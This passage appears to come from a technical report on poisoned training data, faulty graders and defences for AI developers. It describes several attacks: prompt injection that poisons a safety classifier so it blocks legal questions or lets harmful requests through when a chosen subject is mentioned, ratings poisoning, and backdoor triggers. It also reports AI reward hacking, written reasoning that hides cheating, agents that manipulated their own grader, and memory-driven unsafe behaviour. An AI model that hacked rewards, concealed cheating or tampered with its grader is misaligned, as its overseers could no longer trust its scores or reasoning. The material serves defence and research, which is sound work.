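The second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, started with all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The share would be higher if the filter missed any broken tasks.

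Some of these tests were too lenient, so incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers considered this the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. The difference suggests that a company using agents to check its graders may miss many lenient tests and so reward bad work.

Neither audit shows how many faults are in the environments companies train on. Developers often build these environments from public bug fixes too, so they probably have similar faults, but the rate could be higher or lower.

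A faulty test makes an evaluation inaccurate, and if it is used in training it also changes the model. Suppose the tests for the booking function require a helper name that the description does not mention. Eight of Model 1's ten attempts solve the problem, but only two happen to use that name and pass. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each score with the group's average, which here is 0.2.

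| Attempts | Number | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the expected name | 2 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Correct, with another name | 6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Wrong | 2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Training makes both the six correct solutions and the two wrong ones less likely. Model 1 gets better at guessing names but not at checking bookings.

If the program is public, Model 1 may also know the name from pretraining, and it then earns credit for remembering the published code. OpenAI found signs of this on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a setting that the tests required but the description did not explicitly mention.

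A developer can find many of these faults by testing the grader before training. The grader should pass several correct solutions written in different ways and reject several plausible wrong ones. This takes skilled labour. OpenAI needed five or six engineers per problem, so a company might check only a random sample of tasks and every task that no attempt has passed.

Requiring approval from a second, independent grader also helps. If each grader accepts 5% of bad attempts and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 0.25%. But two versions of the same model often make the same mistakes, so the figure could stay close to 5%. Requiring both approvals also rejects more good work. If each grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct solutions and their mistakes are unrelated, almost 10% will be rejected.

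### Manipulated ratings and preference data

User ratings are also grades, and anyone with an account can give them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the answers. The attack therefore relies on prompts that lead the model to give the answer the attacker wants some of the time, so that there is something to reward. The rating would teach the model little if it already gave that answer every time.

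The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The researchers trained it on 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 were poisoned, and then asked it questions without the attacker's prompts. Each multiple-choice question offered one true and one false answer.

| Planted behaviour | Type of question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | Multiple choice | Rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the prompts |
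| False financial news | Multiple choice | Rose from 34% to 80.7% |
| Insecure code | Multiple choice | Rose to 53% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | Appeared in 60% of solutions |
| Invented animal or false news | Open-ended | No lasting effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |

A multiple-choice result of 51% or 53% may mean that the model has become unsure, not that it believes the false answer, because guessing between two answers gives 50%. The false claims mostly failed on open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the planted content appeared in 16% of open-ended answers.

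The insecure code was different because it worked even in open-ended questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that reinforcing something a model can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, companies should worry more about ratings that encourage existing bad behavior than about ratings that introduce made-up stories.

Adding more honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the false news still succeeded in 73% of multiple-choice questions, which resembles the finding that backdoors depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share. The training method mattered much more. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from single answers that users liked or disliked. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the reported effects were 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended questions. These figures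 suggest that DPO was far more resistant, although the researchers call the two methods comparable. Commercial systems may also have safeguards that the experiments left out.

Hired annotators have more power than users because they can change the preference data directly, by adding pairs of answers or reversing the label that marks the better one. Estimates of how many bad pairs an attack needs vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites Pathmanathan and colleagues, who planted backdoors in models by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, and Wu and colleagues, who manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of the labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that an attacker who can only add pairs may need many of them.

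*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested DPO on two models with 10% of the training pairs poisoned. After training, the models preferred the attacker's answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, but on new prompts the attack succeeded in only 30% of cases for one model and 7% for the other. DPO trains a model to rank one answer above another, and a model can learn to do this without becoming likely to write the preferred answer. Developers should therefore test what a model writes as well as what it prefers.

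The company can protect its ratings in several ways, each with a cost.

| Protection | Why it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count at most five ratings per account each month | An attacker needs 40 accounts to supply 200 ratings in a month | Loses ratings from frequent users, who may know the product best |
| Use ratings only from randomly chosen conversations | An attacker cannot decide which ratings count | Leaves far fewer ratings |
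| Leave out answers whose wording came from the user's prompt | Removes the easiest way to get a wanted answer | Also loses honest editing and translation work |
| Hold ratings for a month before training | Gives staff time to find groups of linked accounts | The model responds to real complaints more slowly |
| Have a second annotator check some preference pairs | Can reveal reversed labels | Costs twice as much for those pairs |

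These measures are inferred from how the attacks work, so the company should test them on ratings it has planted itself before relying on them. The last measure is weaker than it seems. If an annotator reverses 40 of 2,000 labels and a colleague checks a random 200, the sample will contain about four reversed labels. If honest annotators disagree on 20% of pairs, the same check will produce about 40 honest disagreements. Staff should look for disagreements that cluster on one subject or favour one answer, because the reversed labels will hardly change the total.

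Researchers are also developing training methods that tolerate bad labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that withstand a limited number of reversed labels, but someone has to choose that limit in advance. *SAFER* examines the features inside a reward model to identify suspicious labels, so it requires access to the model's internals.

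### Defences that train on attacks

Some companies use a separate model, called a safety classifier, to block harmful requests before the chatbot answers them. Attackers keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around such safeguards. In the Rapid Response framework, the developer collects a new jailbreak, has a language model write variations on it, and trains the classifier on those variations. The classifier can then recognise similar attacks, but some of its training data comes from attackers.

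*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed how an attacker could exploit this when they can only submit jailbreaks and have no access to the labels or the harmless examples. The attack uses prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it should treat as data. The submitted jailbreak passes the developer's checks as genuine, but it makes the model that writes variations produce the attacker's examples instead. The pipeline then labels those examples as unsafe.

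The classifier trained on 6,000 examples, half of them harmless user requests and half variations on jailbreaks. Each submission produced three training examples on average, so an attacker needed only 18 submissions to poison about 1% of the data. Huang and colleagues poisoned this share in two kinds of attack on Llama Guard 4, an open safety classifier with 12 billion weights.

In the first attack, the classifier blocked harmless requests of a chosen kind. It rejected all multiple-choice questions in one case and 98% of questions about professional law in another. Across five targeted subjects, it rejected an average of 77.8% of questions, compared with 4.7% for other subjects. Such an attack can be hard to see in overall statistics. If 1% of requests to a chatbot are about law, blocking nearly all of them raises the total share blocked by only about one percentage point.

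In the second case, the classifier let harmful requests through when they also mentioned a particular harmless subject. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary requests that didn't mention that subject. Because the classifier saw the subject only in safe examples, it learned to treat it as a sign that a request was safe. With one subject, the classifier missed 96% of general harmful requests. With another, Harry Potter, it missed 87%, compared with 6% for a classifier trained on clean data.

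One of the two defences Huang and colleagues tested was a language model that inspected every submission before the pipeline used it. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of ordinary jailbreaks and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 submissions to get 18 through. The model missed 24.1% of the hardest type, so an attacker using that type would need only about 75. Limiting submissions per account would therefore make the inspection more useful.

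The other defence replaced the model that wrote the variations with one trained to ignore instructions in its data. In the test on professional law, this cut the share of requests wrongly blocked from 98% to zero. However, the attack used fixed, handwritten instructions, and the researchers expect attackers who adapt to the defence to do better. The experiments used an open classifier and Google's Gemini models, so they do not show how well the attack would work on any company's deployed system.

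A company can also quarantine the updated classifier by having it score real requests for a few days without blocking any. Staff then compare its decisions with the old version's for each subject and format. This would reveal the first kind of attack, but it would miss the second unless harmful requests in the sample happened to contain the chosen subject. Quarantine delays protection against the new jailbreak, so the company can use a temporary rule to block the exact prompts it has seen in the meantime.

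### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score without completing the intended task, and it can happen even when the test isn't faulty. *Coding or Cheating?* explains that the reward specifies only part of the goal, so training reinforces a trick that satisfies the reward just as it would reinforce a real solution. A model can find such a trick by chance, without an attacker or any intention to cheat.

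A shortcut that is rare at first can come to dominate a model's attempts within a few generations of training. Suppose honest attempts at a set of tasks succeed 60% of the time, while a shortcut always passes the tests, and 2% of attempts use the shortcut at first. A company trains each new model on the attempts that passed. Each model uses the shortcut as often as its training data does, and gets no better at the tasks. The odds that an attempt uses the shortcut are then multiplied by 1/0.6, or about 1.67, in each round.

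| Round | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass | Attempts that really solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 61% | 59% |
| 5 | 21% | 68% | 48% |
| 8 | 55% | 82% | 27% |
| 10 | 77% | 91% | 14% |

The pass rate rises the whole time, so somebody who watches only the scores would think the models were improving.

Hidden checks can reverse this growth without catching every shortcut. Let h be the success rate of honest attempts and c the share of shortcuts that the checks catch. A shortcut now passes with probability 1 − c, and shortcuts become rarer if

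1 − c < h

In the example, the checks need to catch just over 40% of shortcuts, but they need to catch more than 95% when tasks are so hard that honest attempts succeed only 5% of the time. A company that gives its model harder tasks therefore has to improve its checks too, or make the tasks easier until honest work earns more reward than cheating.

Experiments suggest that a model can carry the habit of reward hacking from one set of tasks to others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to hack rewards in a small test environment also did so on two other sets of coding problems, though less often on the harder set. Training a model to have a good character may not prevent reward hacking. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, still hacked rewards when it was given character training and then reinforcement learning in environments that it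 could hack.

A more serious concern is that a model that learns to cheat may start to misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid and co-workers at Anthropic reported this in 2025, in a study of the company's production reinforcement learning. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute looked for the same effect outside a production setting in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models consistently learned to hack rewards and became severely misaligned in some evaluations, but not consistently across all of them.

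The same experiments showed that a model's written reasoning can hide cheating. Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour during training. Models trained with this penalty still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Those trained without it reasoned openly about the hack and showed more misalignment elsewhere.

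Agents may also target the grader. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, then studied and manipulated the system that would score them.

The first protection is to keep the grader out of the model's reach. The company can run its own copy of the tests on a separate machine and take only the finished code from the model's workspace. It should also delete the program's later history and block internet access during the task. These measures take some extra computing, and they make tasks less realistic because programmers normally have a program's history and internet access.

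The second is to keep two kinds of hidden checks. One kind counts towards the score, so shortcuts earn less reward, but over time training teaches the model to pass these checks too. The other kind should never affect the score or the choice of training data, so that it continues to show whether attempts with passing scores really solve the task. The company has to write and replace both kinds, and the unscored kind doesn't directly improve the model.

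A third protection is to include tasks that no honest attempt can pass. *It's Just a Small Weapon* used ImpossibleBench, a collection of coding tasks whose tests contradict their descriptions. Every pass counts as a hack, so nobody has to judge the code to measure hacking. The company should use these tasks only for testing, because training on them would reward only cheating.

### Stored memories and skills

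An agent can pick up bad habits without any change to its weights. Suppose a company's support agent gives a customer an unjustified refund, receives a high rating, and saves a note that refunds please customers. The agent reads the note in later conversations and offers more refunds. Retraining the model would not remove the note, because it is stored outside the weights.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call such unintended changes "misevolution". They measured several kinds and tried a simple countermeasure for each, such as instructing the agent to treat memories as references rather than rules.

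| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent gained a memory of strategies | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Agents gained memories of past cases | Unsafe responses, average of several models | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| An automatic method redesigned an agent's workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

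In the first row, the agent spent three rounds solving ordinary programming problems and summarising what worked, so nobody fed it harmful material. The baseline agent had no memory, so the longer prompt may account for part of the change.

The second row covers 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote the memories by hand, so the experiment also shows roughly what an attacker who could write to the memory might achieve. In one case, the remembered successes led a medical agent to offer reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot. The cases were designed to contain misleading patterns, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

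The third row shows how a selection step can act as a bad grader. The redesigned workflow produced three answers and combined them, a seemingly harmless change. Its final step tended to select more detailed answers, which for harmful requests were often the more dangerous ones.

Memory can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. Its safety had collapsed by round 60. The researchers asked only ten test questions every ten rounds, so the timing is approximate, but with monthly safety tests, such a change could go unnoticed for weeks.

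Skills carry a further risk because they often contain code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn the resulting 371 samples into tools. The attack assumes that the agent finds the altered project and considers using it. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the samples. Instructions to assess safety first raised that model's refusal rate to 69.0% and another's from 2.70% to 68.5%, but both still accepted almost a third of the samples.

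Agents also wrote unsafe tools. In 25 pairs of tasks, each agent could make a tool for a harmless first task and then reuse it in a second task where security mattered. On average, the eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. Some tools were faulty from the start, while others were sound but the agent used them without necessary checks. A tool that has passed inspection may therefore need another when the agent uses it for a new purpose.

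A bad memory can affect a model's weights when a company trains the model on what the agent did while using that memory. The refund note itself may never enter a dataset, but conversations in which the agent gave generous refunds will, especially if users rated them highly. Deleting the note afterwards does not remove the habit of giving generous refunds from a model already trained on those conversations.

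The protections for memory work best in combination.

| Protection | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine new entries | An entry applies only to the customer or task that produced it until a person or separate model approves it | The agent learns more slowly |
| Inspect tools twice | Software scans a tool when the agent saves it, and a model judges it again before a new use | Extra computing and delay |
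| Expiry | The system deletes an entry after 30 days unless somebody renews it | Loses lessons about rare problems |
| Rollback | The company keeps daily copies of the memory and restores one from before the fault | May also lose good entries |
| Delayed training | The company waits before it trains on the agent's conversations | The training data are less recent |

Shao and colleagues proposed the double inspection of tools but did not test it. Expiry also has a gap, because an agent that follows a bad entry may write new entries based on it, each with its own 30-day limit.

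For the same reason, a rollback has to remove more than the original entry. Suppose the refund note enters the memory on 1 June and staff discover it on 21 June. By then, the agent has written 40 more entries and handled 300 conversations with the note in its prompt. If the company logged which memories the agent read each time, it might find that only 12 of the 40 entries need deleting. Without such logs, it would have to restore the copy from 31 May and lose all 40. If the company waits 30 days before using conversations for training, it can remove the 300 affected ones before training Model 2 on them.

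## Screening and tracing data before training

The company could remove the 300 bad conversations because it had logged them and had not yet trained on them. The same precautions work for every kind of training data. If a company records where each document came from and holds it for a while before training, it can check the document, limit how much its source contributes, and remove it if the source turns out to be dishonest. Filters that inspect content also help, but poisoned documents can be so rare that almost everything a filter flags is harmless.

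### The order of work

Before checking a document's content, the company should save a fixed copy and compute its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Screening achieves little if somebody can change the document afterwards. The table gives a workable order for all the steps.

| Step | What the company does | What this stops or limits | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
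| 1. Admit sources | Decides which websites, suppliers and accounts may contribute | Text from sites and people it has no reason to trust | Attackers on admitted sites, and stolen accounts |
| 2. Fix a copy | Downloads the data once, hashes each file, and trains only on that copy | Changes after the download | Poison already in the copy |
| 3. Record provenance | Logs the source, the date and every later change | Secret changes by insiders | A harmful document with an accurate record |
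| 4. Remove duplicates | Keeps one copy of each passage | The same planted text on many pages | Reworded copies |
| 5. Screen content | Runs filters and reviews samples | Crude insertions, and code that fails its tests | Well-disguised poison |
| 6. Limit shares | Caps what any one source contributes | Attacks that depend on the poisoned share | Backdoors that need few documents |
| 7. Approve changes | Has a second person sign the final dataset | One insider or agent acting alone | Two people working together |

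Removing duplicates can make it harder to check whether many websites agree. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends this check for uncurated web data. For example, a developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. Deleting the extra copies removes this evidence, so the developer should first count the sites that carry each item. A high count still doesn't prove that the data is trustworthy, because one attacker can post on many sites.

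### What hashes, signatures and records prove

Hashes can protect a dataset distributed as a list of web addresses against attackers who buy expired addresses on the list. If the dataset's makers publish a hash for each item, a developer can recompute the hashes after downloading and discard any item that does not match. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, recommends this check in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The check also discards pages whose owners have made harmless updates. It does not work for pages that the developer collects itself, because there is no trusted earlier version to compare them with. For those pages, a hash can only detect changes made to the copy after download.

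Wikipedia needs a different defence because an attacker can make a false edit just before a snapshot. The NSA advises the people who make snapshots to copy pages in random order, or to freeze edits long enough for editors to review them. Both measures rely on editors who can recognise a malicious edit.

A digital signature links a file's hash to the signer. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this signer approved exactly this file. NSA recommends signing the original data and having each person who changes them sign the new version. The record of changes should be a ledger that people can add to but not edit. The company should also verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, it should stop the run and audit the database.

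These measures prove where data came from and that it has not been altered, but not that its content is trustworthy. A hired writer can hide a backdoor in 250 examples and validly sign them, and an engineer with a valid key can sign a bad dataset. Investigators can still use the signature afterwards to identify whose other work to examine.

A permanent ledger could make it harder to delete personal data on request. The company can avoid this by storing the documents separately and recording only their sources and changes in the ledger.

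Synthetic examples need a longer record, which should include the model version that wrote the example, the prompt, any document in the prompt, and the grader that accepted the result. If the company learns that somebody stole the account of the booking program's maintainer, it can use these records to find every task that uses the program and every solution Model 1 wrote for those tasks. It cannot trace influence that passed through the weights, because training on those tasks may have slightly affected everything Model 1 wrote later. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, list provenance and traceability among the open research problems.

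### Perplexity filters and the base rate

Planted text sometimes looks out of place. A language model can measure this as perplexity, which is high where the model assigns the text low probability. Liang and colleagues tested a perplexity filter against the poison they had designed to spread through synthetic data. The filter averages perplexity over a short window that moves along the text, and flags the text if the average jumps.

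In the test, the crude insertions appeared at random points in otherwise normal answers, while the disguised ones fit their position and the surrounding text.

| Width of the window, in tokens | Clean samples flagged | Crude insertions caught | Disguised insertions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.6% | 87.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | 14.0% | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| 7 | 4.8% | 40.8% | 11.6% |

Liang and colleagues report a precision of 86.5% for crude insertions and the narrowest window, meaning that 86.5% of the flagged samples were poisoned. This figure assumes equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples, but poisoned samples are far rarer in a real training set.

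Suppose that 100 million documents include 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough for a backdoor in the pretraining experiment. The filter with the narrowest window would give these results:

| | Crude insertions | Disguised insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents caught | 218 | 73 |
| Poisoned documents missed | 32 | 177 |
| Clean documents flagged | 13.6 million | 13.6 million |
| Flags for each poisoned document caught | About 62,000 | About 186,000 |

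A reviewer who spent one minute on each flag would need about 227,000 hours, or more than 100 years of full-time work. The filter is 6.4 times as likely to flag a crude insertion as a clean document. That is useful when half the samples are poisoned, but here only one document in 400,000 is poisoned, so only one flagged document in 62,000 is. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could flag only about two of every million clean documents.

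This example combines results from different kinds of data. Liang and colleagues tested the filter on fine-tuning answers with an inserted passage, while the 250 documents were pretraining text containing gibberish, which a perplexity filter might catch more easily. Web text is also more varied than fine-tuning answers, so the false alarm rate could be quite different. But it would have to fall by a factor of tens of thousands before most flags were correct.

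The company could skip the review and discard everything the filter flags. It would then lose 13.6% of its data, probably including much of the dialect, poetry and technical notation that a self-improvement loop already tends to lose. An attacker could also plant more documents to make up for those the filter removes. Getting 250 past the filter would take about 1,950 crude documents but only about 350 disguised ones.

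Other filters have similar limits. NIST notes that cleaning the data works better when poison makes up a fairly large share of it, and that finding poison in a large collection may be very difficult. One older method it describes removes any sample that lowers a model's accuracy. This would probably miss backdoors, because they hardly affect accuracy on ordinary inputs, and testing millions of documents this way would take far too much computing.

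### Comparing sources instead of documents

A filter becomes more useful when the company applies it to one source at a time. Suppose one of the 50 hired writers puts crude insertions into 250 of their 2,000 examples. The filter would flag about 272 examples from an honest writer and about 456 from the dishonest one, of which 218 would be poisoned and 238 clean. An honest writer's count typically varies by only about 15 by chance, so 456 would stand out, and nearly half of the flags in that batch would be correct.

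If the writer disguised the insertions, the count would be about 311. An honest writer with an unusual style could also produce that count, so the company should compare writers with their own earlier work as well as with each other. These checks require a record of who wrote each example.

A cap on each source helps more against some attacks than others. To stop any single writer from supplying 250 examples, the company would need more than 400 writers for its 100,000 examples. A looser cap still limits general damage, which depends on the share of examples that are poisoned. On the web, a cap of ten documents per site would force an attacker to use at least 25 sites to place 250 documents, which is a small obstacle for someone who can post comments automatically.

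### A guarantee from partition and vote

Some defences work without identifying the poisoned documents. In Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, the developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every answer (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*). Each document reaches only one model, so inserting a document can change at most one vote. This holds only if each document is assigned to a part based on the document itself, for example on its hash. Otherwise, one insertion could move other documents into different parts.

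Let V₁ be the number of votes for the winning answer and V₂ the number for the runner-up. The winner is certain to survive k insertions if

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

The lead is divided by 2 because a poisoned model can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. Suppose 1,000 models vote on which department should handle a customer's message. Billing gets 700 votes, technical support gets 200, and other departments share the remaining 100. The lead is 500, so billing is certain to win after 249 insertions, by at least 451 votes to 449, but a 250th could produce a tie.

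The guarantee covers every kind of poison, however well disguised. It also holds if the poison is already in the data. If at most 249 of the documents are poisoned, the models would still have chosen billing without them.

The method suits classification because each model makes one choice from a short list. A language model generates a long series of tokens, each dependent on the earlier ones, so a guarantee for the tenth token fails if an attacker can change the first. The number of possible answers also grows exponentially with length. Many changes to an answer are harmless, so a guarantee that no word will change is often stricter than a user needs.

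Ghitu and Wicker therefore developed a method that can also provide a narrower guarantee, that an attacker cannot make the models produce a particular harmful word or phrase. In the vote above, an attacker would need to capture about 350 models to make a department with no votes win, compared with about 250 to change the result at all. They report guarantees for agents' tool calls when an attacker changes up to 0.5% of the dataset. In preference training, they could guarantee exact wording over stretches of eight tokens. In tests against actual backdoor attacks, splitting the data and voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

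Most of the extra computation comes when the models generate text, because all 1,000 have to run for every token. Training does not take much more computation than usual, because each model sees only its own part of the data. Fine-tuning only part of the model reduces the delay but also weakens the guarantee.

Splitting pretraining data also limits the size of each model. If 1,000 models split 15 trillion tokens, each gets 15 billion, which is enough for only 750 million weights at the efficient ratio of 20 tokens per weight. The models could share one large pretrained base instead, but then the guarantee would not cover poison in the base. The method is more practical for a small classifier, such as one that blocks harmful requests.

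In a self-improvement loop, the number of poisoned documents can also exceed the limit quickly, because a poisoned teacher model can generate thousands of them and affect every part of the data at once.

### Letting the AI screen its own data

An AI system can screen 100 million documents, which is too many for people to read, and can detect problems that a perplexity filter misses, such as a fluent false claim or a small security flaw in code. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested an AI judge on an ordinary backdoor dataset. The judge caught every poisoned sample but also flagged 6% of the clean ones. At that rate, it would flag 6 million clean documents out of 100 million, so if poisoned documents are rare, most of the flagged documents would still be clean.

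Another problem is that models can share blind spots. If Model 1 has learned a false claim, it may not flag that claim in Model 2's data. NIST warns that AI systems that monitor deployed chatbots for harmful content may fail in the same cases as the chatbots themselves. The same reasoning applies to screening training data, although NIST's warning is not about that. A document may also contain instructions aimed at the screener, as in the attacks on safety classifiers.

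Letting the screener change the data creates a more serious risk, because Model 1's biases can then shape Model 2. Deletions leave no trace in the final dataset, so the company should keep everything the screener rejects and compare it, subject by subject, with what the screener accepts.

Three safeguards address different parts of the problem.

| Safeguard | What it adds | Where it fails | Cost |
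|---|---|---|---|
| A screener from a different model family | It does not share Model 1's weights | Different families learn from much of the same web text | A second model to run, perhaps a competitor's |
| Human sampling | An independent estimate of what the screener misses | Very rare poison | The time of skilled reviewers |
| Separated permissions | The screener cannot change or approve data | Poison that nobody recognises | Slower changes to the data |

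Having people review random samples of the whole collection works poorly. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has only a 2.5% chance of including one. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 3,000 documents, up to about 0.1% of the collection, or 100,000 documents, could still be poisoned. Sampling by source works much better. A random sample of 20 from the dishonest writer's 2,000 examples has about a 93% chance of including a poisoned one, though the reviewer still has to recognise it.

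The company should separate permissions first, because this limits what a biased or compromised screener can do even if nobody detects the problem. Model 1 can propose data, a second model can read and flag it, and a simple program that neither model can edit can move the files. A person then approves the dataset and any change to the filter's code or instructions.

### Why inspection may miss subliminal signals

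In *Phantom Transfer*, screening with a model from a different family did not help against the main attack, which builds on subliminal learning. The poisoned data were short, ordinary answers from a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom. When Google's Gemma-3 wrote the data, the word-frequency filters and AI judges caught less than 6% of the samples. One of the judges was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini, which had a full description of the attack and its target.

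Draganov and colleagues then trained other models on the remaining data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target when asked for its favourite of that kind. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | After removing 10% of samples at random | After the informed judge removed samples | After a model paraphrased every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
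| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing cut the rate on this model by more than half for three of the four targets, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect when they call the reductions marginal. The reductions were mostly smaller for the larger GPT-4.1, and no defence worked consistently.

Draganov and colleagues have not identified which features carry the signal, but it probably lies in small choices of wording and framing, spread over thousands of answers that are each reasonable. If so, a judge that looks for suspicious content in single answers would find little.

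Comparing whole datasets might work better. The team also trained a classifier on real poisoned samples to sort new samples into five groups, one clean and four poisoned. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That accuracy is too low to pick out individual samples, but over thousands of samples the classifier could reveal that a dataset is unusual. A real defender would rarely have examples of the same poison to train on.

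The attack worked between model families, so choosing a teacher with a different base model is weaker protection against hidden traits than the original work on subliminal learning suggested. However, most of these experiments used only poisoned training examples. When the team mixed in clean data, the effect depended on the poisoned share, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Limiting each source's share should therefore help more against this attack than against ordinary backdoors. The team did not test whether human reviewers would notice the poisoning.

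### Official guidance and legal duties

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced the NSA guide on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The guide is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that use AI, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It calls filtering malicious data "a best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations not to use web-crawled data if they cannot check it properly. Developers of general language models could hardly follow that advice, because so much of the available text comes from the web.

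The guide makes several other recommendations that suit a self-improvement loop. It advises organisations to secure user feedback as carefully as training data, and anyone building on another developer's model to ask for assurances about the data used to train it. It also says a model's output should generally have the same security classification as its input, so synthetic text based on confidential records would remain confidential.

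The 250-document experiment showed that adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples offers little protection against simple backdoors. The guide, published five months earlier, recommends doing this. An attack could also change a model's performance gradually, although the guide suggests that gradual changes probably come from changes in the world and that abrupt ones are more likely to be attacks. In a self-improvement loop, a planted trait could grow slowly over several generations, and a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

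In its March 2025 taxonomy, which is also voluntary, NIST warns that most defences against backdoors were designed for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. Fendley and colleagues also find that many common defences do not suit particular uses of language models. Because a poisoned model may pass every check, NIST suggests treating the model as an untrusted component and designing applications to limit the harm it can do.

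Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to manage their training data properly, including its origin, labelling and cleaning. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. For systems that keep learning after release, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

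These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The company's coding assistant and support chatbot would probably not count as high-risk, but a version that ranked job applicants would. If the company plans to sell one, it should start keeping provenance records now, because it may not be able to trace the origin of old data later.

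## Testing a trained model for implanted behaviour and recovering from it

Data screening can miss a backdoor, so the company also has to test each finished model. Ordinary tests are poorly suited to finding backdoors because they seldom contain the trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured backdoors that responded to particular combinations of words, and found that they worked on more than 94% of requests containing the trigger. With triggers of two or more words, they activated on at most 0.3% of ordinary requests, and the models' scores on a standard benchmark fell by less than 1%. Attackers aim for normal performance on clean data, which Fendley and colleagues list among the measures of a successful attack.

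### How little a clean result proves

If a tester sends a new model 3,000 ordinary prompts and sees no harmful answer, this limits the rate of harmful answers only to about one in 1,000 for similar prompts, as with a clean sample of 3,000 documents. The test provides almost no information about prompts that contain a trigger.

Trying every possible trigger is not practical either. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, worked mainly with a small model that has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. That allows 2.4 billion two-token triggers and about 119 trillion three-token triggers. At 1,000 prompts per second, testing all the two-token triggers would take 28 days, and testing all the three-token triggers would take about 3,800 years.

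A tester may not need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, though other models were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the trigger could also set off the behaviour. An attacker could make inexact triggers less effective by training the model to ignore them.

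The main tests differ in the access they require.

| Test | Access needed | What the tester looks for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
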